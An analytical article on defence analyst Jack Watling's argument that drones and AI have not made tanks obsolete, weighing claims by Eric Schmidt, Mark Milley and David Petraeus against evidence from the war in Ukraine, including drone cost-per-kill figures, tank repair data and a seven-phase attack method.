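# Jack Watling on whether drones and AI make tanks and traditional armies obsolete

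## Who says drones and AI have made tanks obsolete, and what does Jack Watling reply?

Jack Watling studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He has worked extensively with the Ukrainian armed forces since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and he is a prominent critic of the view that drones and artificial intelligence have made tanks and traditional armies obsolete. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and two retired American generals, Mark Milley and David Petraeus, have made the best-known arguments on the other side. The four men agree on more than their public dispute over tanks suggests.

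Watling is Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences at RUSI, according to its profile *Dr Jack Watling*. He previously held the equivalent post for Land Warfare, and he began as a journalist, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Jack Watling*. He has done fieldwork in Iraq, Mali and Rwanda. He works closely with the British military on how it plans to fight, which gives him unusual access but also ties him to one of the institutions whose future he is judging. His main statement on the subject is *The Arms of the Future*, a book about technology and close combat that he published in 2023.

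A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with nobody on board, flown by a remote pilot or onboard software. Much of the argument concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot steers into the target using the view from its camera. Most drones depend on radio, so each side tries to detect, jam or deceive the other's radio, navigation and control signals, which is called electronic warfare (EW).

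Armour means tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles. A tank has a heavy gun, tracks and thick plating, so its crew can shoot at what they see and keep moving under fire. Armies do not expect tanks to survive alone. They use combined arms, which means using different kinds of force together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. For instance, infantry deal with soldiers hiding with anti-tank missiles, while tanks deal with machine guns that would stop the infantry.

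### What "obsolete" can mean

Someone who calls the tank obsolete may mean that a cheap weapon can destroy it, that an army would get more fighting power by spending the money on something else, or that armies no longer have to do the job that tanks do.

Whether tanks are vulnerable, whether they are worth buying, and whether armies still need the job they do are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. A single bullet can kill an infantryman, yet armies still use infantry. A tank could also be a poor buy while its job remained necessary, if some other machine did that job better. People who argue about tanks often move from vulnerability to value to need in a few sentences, so it matters how far each of them takes the argument.

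### Eric Schmidt and Mark Milley

Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which links the Pentagon with the technology industry, from 2016, and later helped lead a national commission on AI and security. He makes the strongest claim against tanks. At a conference in Saudi Arabia in October 2024, he said that the world's tanks are "largely useless now" because "a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank". Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* gives the full passage, in which he says the United States should give away the thousands of tanks it has in storage and buy drones. Fornusek's *Ex-Google CEO urges US to buy drones instead of 'useless' tanks* also quotes his prediction that drone war "will get rid of eventually tanks, artillery, mortars".

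He made the argument more fully in May 2025, in a conversation that the Milken Institute published as *The Future of Warfare*. "Nobody uses tanks anymore," he said, and of the American Abrams tanks, "we just don't need them". Price was only part of his reasoning. He said drones watch the front so closely that a soldier who sees one overhead will be dead in three minutes, a rule of thumb he had heard in Ukraine. Weapons also change faster than armies can buy them. The Russians copy a Ukrainian innovation within six weeks, he said, while a new American weapon takes about 16 years from start to finish. At those rates, the threat could change more than a hundred times before a tank begun today is finished.

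In the same conversation, Schmidt qualified his headline claim. He said Ukrainian troops do use tanks and armoured carriers, for about ten minutes every 12 hours, in the half-light when neither thermal nor ordinary cameras work well. The vehicles rush people in and out of the tunnels where soldiers shelter near the front. They have become very dangerous to use, but somebody still has to cross that ground, and crews still prefer to do it behind armour. Schmidt also admitted that he had advised building drones that find and hit their targets by AI, and had wrongly expected that to be enough. Radio links that can get through Russian electronic warfare turned out to be vital, partly because targets move and partly because people want to see what they are hitting.

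Schmidt asserts that tanks are cheap to destroy and no longer worth having. He thinks they won't be needed because he expects robots to do the fighting while their operators sit far away, so there would be no crew to protect.

Schmidt also sells drones. At the time of the Saudi speech, Fornusek noted a Forbes report that Schmidt had been quietly building a military drone start-up, White Stork. According to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025), he signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister in July 2025 as chief executive of Swift Beat, which undertook to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year at cost price. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media traced Swift Beat to an Estonian firm whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt, and reported that it had at one point used the White Stork name.

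Schmidt's American business has grown since. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reports that Perennial Autonomy, which Schmidt founded in 2023, won a $500 million Pentagon contract for counter-drone technology and then an order for 8,000 drones. Ukraine also flies the Hornet, a strike drone that Schmidt has helped fund. Udinmwen (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon*, puts its cost at about $5,000, the same price Schmidt uses in his comparison with the tank. When he tells governments to buy drones instead of tanks, he is recommending something that his own companies make. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and he has been to the front often enough to come under bombing there twice.

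Two months before the Saudi speech, Schmidt made a more careful argument with Milley, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019 to 2023 was the most senior officer in the American armed forces. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) wrote that "increasingly autonomous weapons systems and powerful algorithms" will dominate future wars, and that having the most people or the best jets, ships and tanks will not decide them. They noted that a team of ten FPV drones at $500 each can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. They wanted small, highly mobile units, possibly modelled on American special forces, and much faster buying of weapons.

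They were restrained about the tank itself, writing that the Abrams "might struggle" against swarms of cheap drones and that American tanks lack the means to defend themselves from such attacks. An army could address that vulnerability with better defences or with fewer tanks. They also expected ground robots to lead the first phase of a war and human soldiers to follow. Their main historical example even lends some support to Watling's view. They observed that all the advanced countries had tanks, aircraft and radios before the Second World War, and that Germany gained its early advantage by combining them.

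Both men were cautious about timing and method when they discussed the article on American public radio. Michigan Public's *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future* (2024) quotes Milley saying of the new warfare that "it's not here in full yet" and comparing the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza to film trailers. Schmidt credited Ukraine's advance into the Russian region of Kursk largely to drones, but he said they were there "to support combined operations on the ground", which is not a claim that drones can win alone.

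The article discloses that Schmidt has long invested in defence technology companies. Milley, whose known business role is in banking, became a senior adviser to JPMorgan Chase in February 2024 and briefs its leaders and clients on dangers around the world, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Hires Retired General Mark Milley as Senior Adviser* (2024). The phrase "largely useless" was Schmidt's alone, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Milley.

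### David Petraeus

Petraeus makes the most serious case, because he starts from what is happening to soldiers rather than from what weapons cost. He commanded coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and then directed the CIA. He is also Senior Vice President of RUSI, the institute where Watling works.

Petraeus set out his view in a September 2026 episode of a RUSI podcast, which the institute summarises in *The Future of War*. Uncrewed systems now cause nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded on the front line. Ukraine makes around eight million drones a year, and its engineers update the software weekly and the hardware every few weeks, a pace that no Western procurement system matches. Traditional armoured manoeuvre, in which tank forces move with supporting fire to gain an advantage over the enemy, has "effectively stopped", and a dense zone of surveillance and strike drones has taken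 its place along the front. Petraeus concludes that armies need a complete overhaul of doctrine, force structure, training, procurement and personnel, far larger than the changes he oversaw in Iraq. He expects people with a stake in older weapons to resist it. *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes him repeating the call in October and reports his praise for the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command.

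Petraeus also has business interests, though they are less closely tied to the drone trade than Schmidt's. RUSI's *General (Retd) David H Petraeus* lists him as a partner in the investment firm KKR, a personal venture investor, and chairman of the international advisory board of Advanced Navigation, which makes navigation systems.

Petraeus's casualty figure is strong evidence that drones dominate the killing at the front, but weaker evidence about tanks, since it counts dead and wounded men, most of whom may have been nowhere near one. It also covers only one side's weapons, and Ukraine turned to cheap drones partly to make up for its shortage of other resources. The observation that manoeuvre has stopped describes what the two armies can do at present, and an army that cannot advance may need a way of advancing more than ever. Petraeus clearly thinks armour is vulnerable, and his remark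 about older weapons suggests he thinks armies overvalue some of them. In RUSI's account, he does not say that tanks are useless or that their job has gone.

### Watling's reply

Watling accepts that tanks are vulnerable, and he doubts that engineers can solve this by adding armour. He told the Telegraph, in remarks that appear in RUSI's *Is this the end of the tank?*, that a tank must be narrow enough to travel on a railway wagon. Its tracks will steer properly only if their length is about 1.4 times the distance between them, so the limit on width also limits length. Designers therefore have little room for heavier protection. In the book he says that lethality is improving exponentially and protection only logarithmically, so each further gain in protection is harder to achieve than the last. He and his colleague Nick Reynolds have also written, in RUSI's *Armoured Manoeuvre*, that "it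 must be doubted whether existing concepts of armoured manoeuvre will remain viable".

Watling disagrees with Schmidt about whether armies still need tanks. He argues in RUSI's *Tank fleets* that tanks will not disappear, because "militaries will continue to need mobile protected firepower". Drones can destroy a great deal from a distance, but soldiers still have to take and hold ground, and they have to move under fire to do it. Rob Lee, another analyst of the war, also argued that armoured vehicles with guns remain important. He blamed Russia's early tank losses on weak logistics and poor use of combined arms.

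Watling thinks tanks are still valuable if both their design and the formations they fight in change. Frank Hoffman, a former Marine who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the six-vehicle assault platoon that Watling proposes. Two of the vehicles are tanks of no more than 54 tons, well below the weight of the latest Abrams, with active protection systems that intercept incoming weapons. The other four carry lighter cannon to suppress enemy troops and shoot at drones.

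Watling also wants existing armies to change. His central complaint in the book is that they "retain tried and tested structures while adding new capabilities onto their platforms", which he thinks inefficient and expensive. He would regroup land forces around four functions (manoeuvre, fires, assault and support) and work upwards from the tasks that soldiers have to perform. Joshua Huminski, in Wavell Room's *#WavellReviews the Arms of the Future*, points out that no Western army can start from a blank sheet as Watling could. Huminski calls the result more evolutionary than revolutionary, whereas Hoffman reads Watling as an opponent of slow, evolutionary change. Both readings are fair, because Watling takes the conservative view that the drone is one tool among many but also asks armies to rebuild their units to use it properly.

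Around the time of the book's launch, Watling told Forces News, in *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*, that artillery had caused 80% of the casualties in Ukraine. "The thing that's killing people is the artillery," he said. He described drones as an "enabler", useful above all for showing the gunners where to aim. If Petraeus's figure is even roughly right, that part of his case is now out of date. Watling's other reasons did not depend on it. Drones need trained pilots, tolerable weather and, at night, costly thermal cameras, and they have to operate through electronic warfare.

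Watling gives drones a larger role in his newest statement, RUSI's *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*, written with Robert Tollast and published in November 2026. They judged that uncrewed systems are becoming essential to infantry, and recommended that battalions shift much of their reconnaissance to drones and form dedicated teams to intercept enemy drones. They still denied that drones can replace infantry, mortars or anti-tank weapons. Tollast told Forces News, in *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel*, that the British Army should study the limits and inefficiencies of Ukraine's "drone-ization" as well as its successes. The paper deals with infantry battalions, so the case for keeping the tank has to rest on other evidence.

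## Does the record of drones against tanks show that the tank is finished?

Watling's main figures on drones and armour come from *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which he and Nick Reynolds published in February 2025. The paper is based on fieldwork in Ukraine in November 2024 and January 2025, when they interviewed soldiers from two air assault brigades, a marine brigade, a mechanised brigade, a jaeger (light infantry) brigade and assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts. They call it "a series of field notes" and say that it is not an academic study. Their percentages are working estimates from the units they visited, and other brigades might have given different ones.

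They found that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, and that most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them. Yet drones caused 60–70% of Russia's losses of vehicles, guns and other equipment, counting both damaged and destroyed items. Drones can cause most of the losses even if they usually fail, provided an army launches enough of them. A single Ukrainian drone regiment or brigade might use more than 10,000 FPV drones a month, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war.

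Watling thinks the drones' share is so high partly because Ukraine was short of artillery. He cites an engagement in which five guided shells stopped three tanks in two minutes. If Ukraine had had more such shells, its guns would have hit more of the targets and the drones' share would have been smaller, even if the drones had performed just as well. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments later told him they used FPV drones very inefficiently because they had little else to use.

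This is a fair point about how to read a percentage, but it has limits. One engagement shows what guided shells can do in good conditions, and it doesn't give a failure rate to compare with the drones'. Russia, which had more resources, also copied Ukraine's drone tactics, so a shortage of shells can't be the whole reason for the shift. An army also has to plan around the weapons it can get, and Ukraine could build drones at home while American aid was intermittent.

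Watling's estimates have changed a lot since he told Forces News that artillery had caused 80% of the casualties. That figure was probably reasonable for the first year of the war. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a French study that put drones' share of casualties below 10% in 2022 and at up to 80% in 2025. Petraeus's figure for 2026 is higher still. These numbers don't form a single series, since some count people and Watling's 2025 figure counts equipment, but they all suggest that drones cause a growing share of losses. Watling's early figure went out of date as the war changed, and his later percentages may do so just as quickly.

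### What it costs to destroy a tank with drones

The drones' failure rate does little to weaken Schmidt's comparison of a $5,000 drone with a $5 million tank, though defenders of the tank often cite it. The average number of drones needed to destroy one tank is 1 divided by (the share of drones that arrive × the share of hits that destroy the tank). If 40% arrive and half of the hits destroy the tank, that is 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5), or 5 drones. If 20% arrive, it is 10. Watling and Reynolds put the share of hits that destroy the tank below half, so the actual averages would be higher.

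At Schmidt's price, 5 to 10 drones cost $25,000 to $50,000, and the tank costs 100 to 200 times as much.

Other estimates are similar. Tech Wars' *Pressure on the Tank?* cites a first-hand log of FPV missions in which 43% hit the intended target, about a third were lost to electronic warfare, and a quarter never took off. It also cites an estimate by the Polish research centre OSW that 60–80% of successful strikes don't destroy the target. Together, these figures imply about 6 to 12 drones per kill. Trench Art reports official figures from one Ukrainian drone brigade that work out at about seven sorties per target destroyed, although not all the targets were tanks and some of the sorties were by reusable bomber drones.

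Even if only 20% of drones hit a tank and only 20% of those hits destroy it, destroying one tank takes an average of 25 drones, which cost $125,000. By Schmidt's figures, the drones would cost as much as the tank only if it took 1,000 of them to destroy it, and nobody reports a number close to that.

The calculation is rough. The arrival rate covers every kind of target, and a tank carrying jammers may be harder to reach than a truck. The calculation also leaves out the pilots, whom the enemy hunts, and the reconnaissance drones that find the targets. Watling found that one reconnaissance drone team's equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes. The tank price of $5 million is too high for most of the tanks Russia loses. Tech Wars prices a new T-90M at $3–4.5 million, and a tank from the 1970s with a reconditioned engine must be worth far less. But Tech Wars also prices an FPV drone at about $500,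 a tenth of Schmidt's figure. These adjustments change the ratio but don't reverse it.

So the drones' failure rate does not rebut the cost argument. If Watling is right that tanks are still worth having, it must be because damaged tanks can return to the fight and what they do in the meantime justifies the expense.

### Hits, repairs and weight

His evidence on repair comes from a second paper, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), published eight months after the first. He drew on regular contact with brigades at the front and on closer observation of three assault units, two drone regiments and two experimental brigades. He chose units that had achieved "disproportionate success", and says that most of the Ukrainian army does not fight as they do.

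Watling reports that suitably modified armoured vehicles can survive 10–15 FPV hits with damage that workshops can repair. One platoon had been running four captured Russian tanks for more than a year. Its crews accepted that they would take two to 12 hits in each operation. The tanks were still in good condition, though the platoon regularly had to replace their armour.

This is much better than the February figures would suggest. If every hit carries the same risk, a vehicle has an even chance of surviving ten hits only if each hit has no more than about a 7% chance of destroying it. That is far lower than "fewer than half" suggests. Either the modified vehicles are far tougher than the average target, or Watling saw the lucky ones. He could not have visited a platoon that had lost its four tanks in the first month. He doesn't say how many modified vehicles went out and how many came back,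 which would settle the question.

Suppose the 10–15 hits are typical all the same. At the February arrival rates, the enemy has to launch 25 to 75 drones to land that many. At Schmidt's price, those drones cost $125,000 to $375,000, still much less than a new tank. But if the crew then drives home and the workshop fits new plates, the enemy has used those drones only to destroy a set of plates and take up some mechanics' time. The enemy also has to get that many drones to the right place while the tank is still attacking, which is sometimes possible. A Ukrainian soldier whose job is shooting down drones told Reuters that he once saw 54 attack a single target within an hour.

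The Ukrainians whom Watling interviewed regard mobility, endurance and ease of repair as the critical qualities in a tank. They generally consider Western tanks too heavy and too hard to fix. Crews like these tanks for their protection, but after a few operations too many are in the workshop. Commanders who expect repairs to be slow struggle to find a task worth the risk. The interviewees also dislike Russia's "turtle tanks", which carry so much improvised protection that the turret can't turn freely. They prefer to hang extra protection from the turret, so that it turns with the gun. Watling advises NATO armies to make ease of repair a key requirement for new vehicles.

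Watling also gives the tank a fairly small role. A Ukrainian brigade has about one company of armour, and using tanks in large numbers is extremely difficult because of the supplies they need. He calls platoons of tanks "indispensable" for their firepower and for drawing fire away from the infantry. He says protected mobility, the armoured carriers that move infantry, supplies and wounded under fire, matters even more. Someone who agreed with all of this could still decide to buy more carriers and fewer tanks.

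### Why Russia's tanks left the front

The strongest evidence against Watling is in the same paper. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 Russian tanks operating within 70 km of the front line. In May 2023, it had detected 470 on the southern axis alone. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because Russia had strong reason to keep tanks in the south in May 2023, when Ukraine was about to attack there, and because surveillance misses hidden tanks. But the 2025 count was 95% lower even though it covered the whole front, and that difference is too large to dismiss.

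Ukrainian crews had pulled back too. In February 2026, Reuters reported that Valentyn Bohdanov, who commands a tank platoon in the Kharkiv region, was keeping his captured T-72 under netting and using it as a nearly static gun. Tanks "won't enter an open field", he said, because drones would hit them repeatedly. He thought the army should cut back on tanks and buy more long-range artillery. The platoon commander in Watling's example came to the opposite view, so such evidence depends a lot on whom a researcher meets. Rob Lee told Reuters that crews still used tanks in towns and in bad weather, and that it was too soon to write them off.

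Russia may have held its tanks back for fear of drones, or because it was running out of them. In early 2025, the shortage looked like a strong explanation. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which counts the world's armed forces each year, forecast that if Russia kept up its 2024 tempo and losses, it would lack the tanks for effective offensives beyond early 2026 (European Security & Defence, 2025). The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* cites a count of 4,030 Russian tanks lost by June 2025, and gives both drones and those losses as reasons Russia could no longer mass armour.

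Later figures favour the drones. Russia did not keep up its 2024 tempo. Analysts at Warspotting, who count wrecks in photographs and video, recorded Russian losses of vehicles of all kinds halving within a few weeks in April and May 2025, to fewer than eight a day, compared with 16 a day in 2024. Trench Art's *Russia Parked Its Tanks In 2025* (2026) notes that the fall coincided with the end of the battle for Kursk, which may account for some of it. A shortage of tanks probably doesn't explain the fall, because Russia has more in service now than the roughly 3,000 it had before the invasion. The IISS counts about 3,460 in service and 2,100 in storage, according to www1.ru's *Russia built 1.3 times more tanks than the US* (2026).

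Euromaidan Press' *Russia may soon have more tanks than pre-war* (2026) estimates that Russia could soon field 4,700 tanks. It starts from the 3,000, subtracts about 4,400 lost, and adds about 1,000 newly built and 5,100 restored from storage. Some of those were still waiting for repair, which helps explain why the total is higher than the IISS count. It puts current losses at about one tank a day, down from "dozens per day", but 4,400 tanks in 52 months is fewer than three a day, so losses have fallen by much less than those figures suggest.

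Depletion still matters, because Russia can't draw on its stored tanks like this again. Of the 2,088 left in storage, only about 851 can realistically be restored, Euromaidan Press reports, and some of those are T-54s and T-55s, designs from the early Cold War. A commander who knows that his next thousand tanks will be the last cheap ones has a reason to save them. Fear of drones is still the main explanation for holding tanks back, but depletion adds to it.

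Drones' success in deterring the use of vehicles raises problems for both sides of the argument. According to Trench Art, Russia took 30% more ground in 2025 after parking its vehicles, because men on foot could slip past drones that easily spotted a vehicle. If an army can advance faster without tanks, Watling's claim that armies still need them looks weaker. But perhaps 100,000 Russians died in that year's advance, and Watling points out that Ukraine was so short of infantry that its line had gaps to slip through. Against a fully manned line, the same tactic might have gained much less. The problem for Schmidt is that Russia's army has suffered more from cheap drones than any other and has still restored thousands of tanks, presumably because its generals expect to need them.

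### The return of armour in 2026

In March, Trench Art's *Russia Parked Its Tanks For A Whole Year* (2026) reported that Russia was using its tanks again, after a year in which more than 400,000 of its soldiers had been killed or wounded, and that the first mechanised assaults had gone badly. In November, Russia stepped up these assaults near Dobropillia and Kostiantynivka and lost more equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Intensifies Offensive on Donbas Fortress Belt, Losing More Equipment* (2026).

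Fog gave the vehicles some cover. On 13 November, it cut Ukrainian drone sorties in half for nine hours, and Russian armour and infantry attacked. Axe (2026), in *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways*, calls the results mixed. The Ukrainians still spotted one column of infantry fighting vehicles nine miles short of the disputed ground, and he writes that it "never stood a chance". Losses would be expected to rise when more vehicles go forward, so rising losses alone don't show whether each attack has become more or less likely to succeed. Showing that would require a count of vehicles sent as well as vehicles lost.

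Ukraine's return to armour went better. In late August 2026, its forces retook more than 200 square kilometres and 14 settlements with minimal losses, using drones, infantry and tanks with extra protection. pressorg24's *ВСУ возвращают танки на поле боя благодаря новой тактике* (2026) takes these details from a New York Times report, in which Watling said that the Ukrainians now had a method and evidence that it worked. The Lithuanian version of that report, Meheut and Konovalova's *Pribloškė net karo ekspertus*, describes two tanks rolling along a paved road towards a front-line village while Russian drones struck their hulls. This is the best support that Watling's view of the tank has had, but it is only one offensive, and Ukraine lacks the soldiers and equipment to repeat it widely.

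### A different defence of the tank

Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, who commanded Britain's 1st Royal Tank Regiment, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The tank is not dead*, published in October 2026. He argues that an army needs firepower, mobility and protection together, and can't manoeuvre or win decisively without all three. His example is a Ukrainian attack at Vilkhuvatka, in the Kupiansk district, by one tank and one Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. Both had extra protection against FPV drones and support from Ukrainian drones. They fired on Russian infantry positions, came under several drone attacks on the way out, and returned undamaged.

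He admits that extra armour alone will not save a tank from every drone, and he gives much of the credit to trained crews and supporting drones. But he has far more confidence in the tank than Watling does. In a Telegraph article that InternetUA's *Війна дронів* (2026) summarises, he expected drones and other robotic systems to provide up to 80% of an army's fighting power, with a smaller number of highly capable tanks acting as mobile command posts. He wants the British Army's new Challenger 3 to direct a family of uncrewed machines that would protect it.

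Watling doubts that designers can add much more protection to a tank, because its size is limited. His Ukrainian interviewees want a vehicle that a workshop can quickly return to action, and de Bretton-Gordon concedes that tanks need constant maintenance close to the front. Putting the command post inside a small number of sophisticated tanks would also make each one more expensive to lose and a more attractive target, and Schmidt's comparison relies on that weakness. The undamaged return of two vehicles from Vilkhuvatka is encouraging, but Watling's argument doesn't depend on it, because the tank crews he describes expect to be hit and plan to have the tank running again for the next attack.

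## How does Watling think armies can attack under constant drone surveillance?

Watling describes how armies might attack under constant drone surveillance in the October 2025 paper that supplied his evidence on repairs. He based his account on interviews and observation in the same units, which he had chosen for their success, so the paper can show that the method has worked but not how often. He spoke to people at every level from platoons to the staffs who plan whole operations, and withheld the units' names and planned amounts of equipment for security. The method isn't official doctrine. Officers described similar steps in different words, and Watling sorted them into seven phases.

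### Why the old way of attacking fails

In the usual form of combined arms manoeuvre, an army gathers armour, infantry and artillery at one point, surprises the enemy there, and breaks up the defence before it can recover. Ukraine planned its 2023 offensive this way. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) report in *Preliminary lessons from Ukraine's offensive operations, 2022–23* that 12 armoured and mechanised brigades were to break through on a 30 km front and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days. They judged the original concept sound, although the offensive failed. By October 2025, Watling had more doubts about the concept itself.

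Surprise has become difficult because drones, satellite links and other sensors let the defender watch an attacker assemble. Ukrainian troops routinely lay mines across the expected route while the Russians are still gathering. A large force also gives the defender more to hit. Defenders now have accurate weapons with enough range to destroy the vehicles an attack most depends on, such as mine-clearers, before they reach the front. Troops in neighbouring sectors can fire on the attackers too.

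If some of the attackers break through anyway, they quickly use up fuel and ammunition. The defender attacks the supply vehicles behind them, because these are often easier targets than the tanks. The attackers run short of supplies before they can exploit the gap, which gives the defender time to form a new line.

Russia has responded by sending soldiers forward in groups of two to five, while a command post watches by drone and guides them by radio. Once enough have gathered near Ukrainian positions, others rush forward on motorbikes, in buggies and sometimes in armoured vehicles. Watling says this method has become better at causing Ukrainian casualties but remains inefficient, because Russia trains its infantry badly and does little to support them when they find an opening.

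### The seven phases

The Ukrainian planners Watling interviewed divide the battlefield according to what can affect the fighting. The contested zone is the strip where the two sides' troops are in contact, usually about 15 km across. Its edges tend to be open ground, such as a river or an exposed road, where moving supplies is difficult. The middle battle area extends up to about 30 km beyond the contested zone, and enemy drones and artillery there can strike into it. The deep area, farther back, contains reserves, depots and factories that may matter later but can't affect the present fight.

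An attacker has to deal with the middle battle area first, because the weapons there would otherwise destroy the assault. The whole operation usually takes five to ten days.

The attacker first surveys the guns, air defences, jammers, drone pilots and supply routes that support the chosen sector, largely using reconnaissance drones and equipment that picks up radio signals. The attacker must also fight the enemy's reconnaissance, or the enemy may shoot down its drones and kill their operators.

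The attacker then isolates the sector. Drones destroy exposed targets and laser-guided shells destroy protected ones, while mines and further drone attacks make the roads dangerous for supplies and replacements. Some traffic can still get through, as long as the defender loses at least as much in each relief effort as it delivers. Once the defender can't replace his losses, the attacker degrades the positions inside the sector, using FPV and bomber drones to hit command posts, weapons and ammunition.

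Each of these three phases takes 24 to 48 hours. The next three follow in quick succession when conditions are right, ideally in bad weather and at the time of day when thermal cameras lose contrast. Schmidt had heard that troops moved their vehicles at about the same time of day.

The attacker keeps FPV drones over the defenders to fix them in place. Many of these drones have no particular target and are there to make movement too dangerous, so that the attacker's information about the defenders' positions stays accurate. Artillery, rockets and jamming then suppress the defenders, along with guns mounted on uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), which are remotely driven or partly autonomous. Infantry, tanks and armoured carriers advance only after this, to close with and destroy the remaining defenders.

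In the last phase, consolidation, fresh infantry relieve the assault troops and dig new positions because the enemy knows where the old ones are. The mines that had cut off the defenders now help stop a counterattack, and the force can start planning for the next sector.

This method largely gives up surprise. A defender who loses his supply routes and drone pilots over several days will probably guess that an assault is coming. Watling objected to the old method because a defender who sees an attack coming can move forces to meet it, so his answer has to be that isolating the defender stops those forces from arriving. If it doesn't, the attacker has given the enemy most of a week's warning.

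### What the drones can't do

Drones take part in all seven phases, but Watling argues that they can't do the whole job, partly because of their physical limits. FPV drones don't work in bad weather, most carry too little explosive for well-protected targets, and troops can protect a position against them fairly easily. Their pilots have to stay still while flying, and the enemy hunts them. As pilots have moved back for safety, their drones have lost reach. Most FPV kills now happen within 3 km either side of Ukraine's forward positions. A bigger drone could carry a bigger warhead, but it would cost more and be easier to shoot down.

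The attacker needs to jam enemy drones just as its infantry and vehicles cross open ground, but that jamming also interferes with its own drones. Unguided shells are especially useful then because they don't need a signal. Howitzers also fire within moments of a request, and their shells can collapse a dugout.

Some of these limits are weaker than they were. Fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable instead of using radio, are immune to jamming. Watling reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units thought little of the long-range drones they used as flying bombs, because they rarely succeeded and the Russians easily intercepted them. By the following spring, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, credited newer long-range drones with disrupting Russian supplies more than 100 km behind the front. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*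 (2026) cites Russian military bloggers who said that jamming did not work against the Hornet. Drones may therefore do more of the isolating than Watling expected, but bad weather and deep dugouts remain a problem.

Even if drones hit everything they can see, soldiers still have to enter the trench and hold it. In the sixth phase, tanks draw the defenders' fire and kill those who expose themselves to shoot. Carriers protect the soldiers from shell fragments on the way. Ukrainian units prefer wheeled carriers because troops have to assemble far back and speed shortens the dangerous part of the journey, but they keep tracked ones for bad ground. After the soldiers get out, the vehicles ideally stay close and can use their cannon against any position that resists.

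The armour does this after other weapons have spent five phases removing much of what threatens it. In Watling's scheme, tanks depend on drones and artillery to reach the fight, then support the infantry in a way that drones and artillery do less well.

### How good are the loss figures?

Watling cites loss rates as clear evidence that this method works. Ukrainian officers told him that successful attacks using it lose about 5% of the force in favourable terrain and 10% in unfavourable terrain. Unsuccessful assaults without it lose up to 50%.

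The figures don't show that the method reduces losses. Watling acknowledges in a footnote that they come from only two commanders and a small sample. Both men had helped to develop the tactics, so they were judging their own work. The comparison is also between successful attacks that used the method and unsuccessful ones that didn't. If the method made no difference, and every attack in difficult terrain lost 10% of the force when it succeeded and 50% when it failed, the commanders could still have given Watling the same figures. A fair test would also need the losses from failed attacks that used the method and successful attacks that didn't, as well as how often attacks succeeded with and without it.

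Watling's better argument is that a commander can stop at any phase. If the isolation fails, the infantry don't have to attack, and until they do, most of the risk falls on machines and on crews farther back, which should save lives. Being able to stop also makes the figures look better, because a commander who cancels on the fourth day has used up a lot of drones and shells but has no failed assault to report.

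Even the low loss rates add up. An assault force that lost 5% of its soldiers in each attack and received no replacements would have 60% of them left after ten attacks, or 35% if it lost 10% each time. An army using this method to retake a lot of ground would still need a steady supply of trained infantry.

### Does the method answer Petraeus?

Petraeus thinks that traditional armoured manoeuvre has stopped, and Watling's paper supports him on large formations. The attacks in the paper use armour in platoons, typically of three or four tanks, whereas the 2023 plan needed 12 brigades. Watling's method also has no phase in which massed tanks drive through a gap and keep going.

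Conditions on most of the front in 2025 also support him. Mick Ryan visited Ukraine that October and reports in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that vehicle movement within 15 km of the front was "difficult to impossible" and that infantry had to walk 10–15 km to their positions. Ryan still agrees with Watling that drones complement tanks, artillery and infantry. He also warns that much of the data behind claims for drones comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources.

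Armoured vehicles got farther in 2026. ISW reports that in March, Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached points 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka, after Ukraine suppressed Russian drones there. ISW says that bringing such vehicles so close to the Russian drones was "categorically impossible" in 2025. That must be an exaggeration, since the tank platoon Watling describes was attacking that year. But in May ISW judged that neither side could yet carry out operational manoeuvre (movement on a scale that changes a whole campaign), and that Ukraine's advantage would last only until Russia adapted.

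Operation Vivaldi is the fullest test so far. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps began this counteroffensive near Lyman, in northern Donetsk, in the spring of 2026, and it probably includes the August gains that Watling cited as evidence that the Ukrainians had a working method. *An Overture to Victory* (Rose, 2026) describes preparation that closely resembles Watling's early phases. The corps received two extra drone brigades and attacked river crossings and supply routes until Russian drone units ran short of people, parts and power. The corps also says it killed experienced pilots from Rubicon, Russia's elite drone organisation, which Russia then withdrew from the area. Many of the drones were Hornets, which Schmidt helped fund, and they helped armoured vehicles return to combat.

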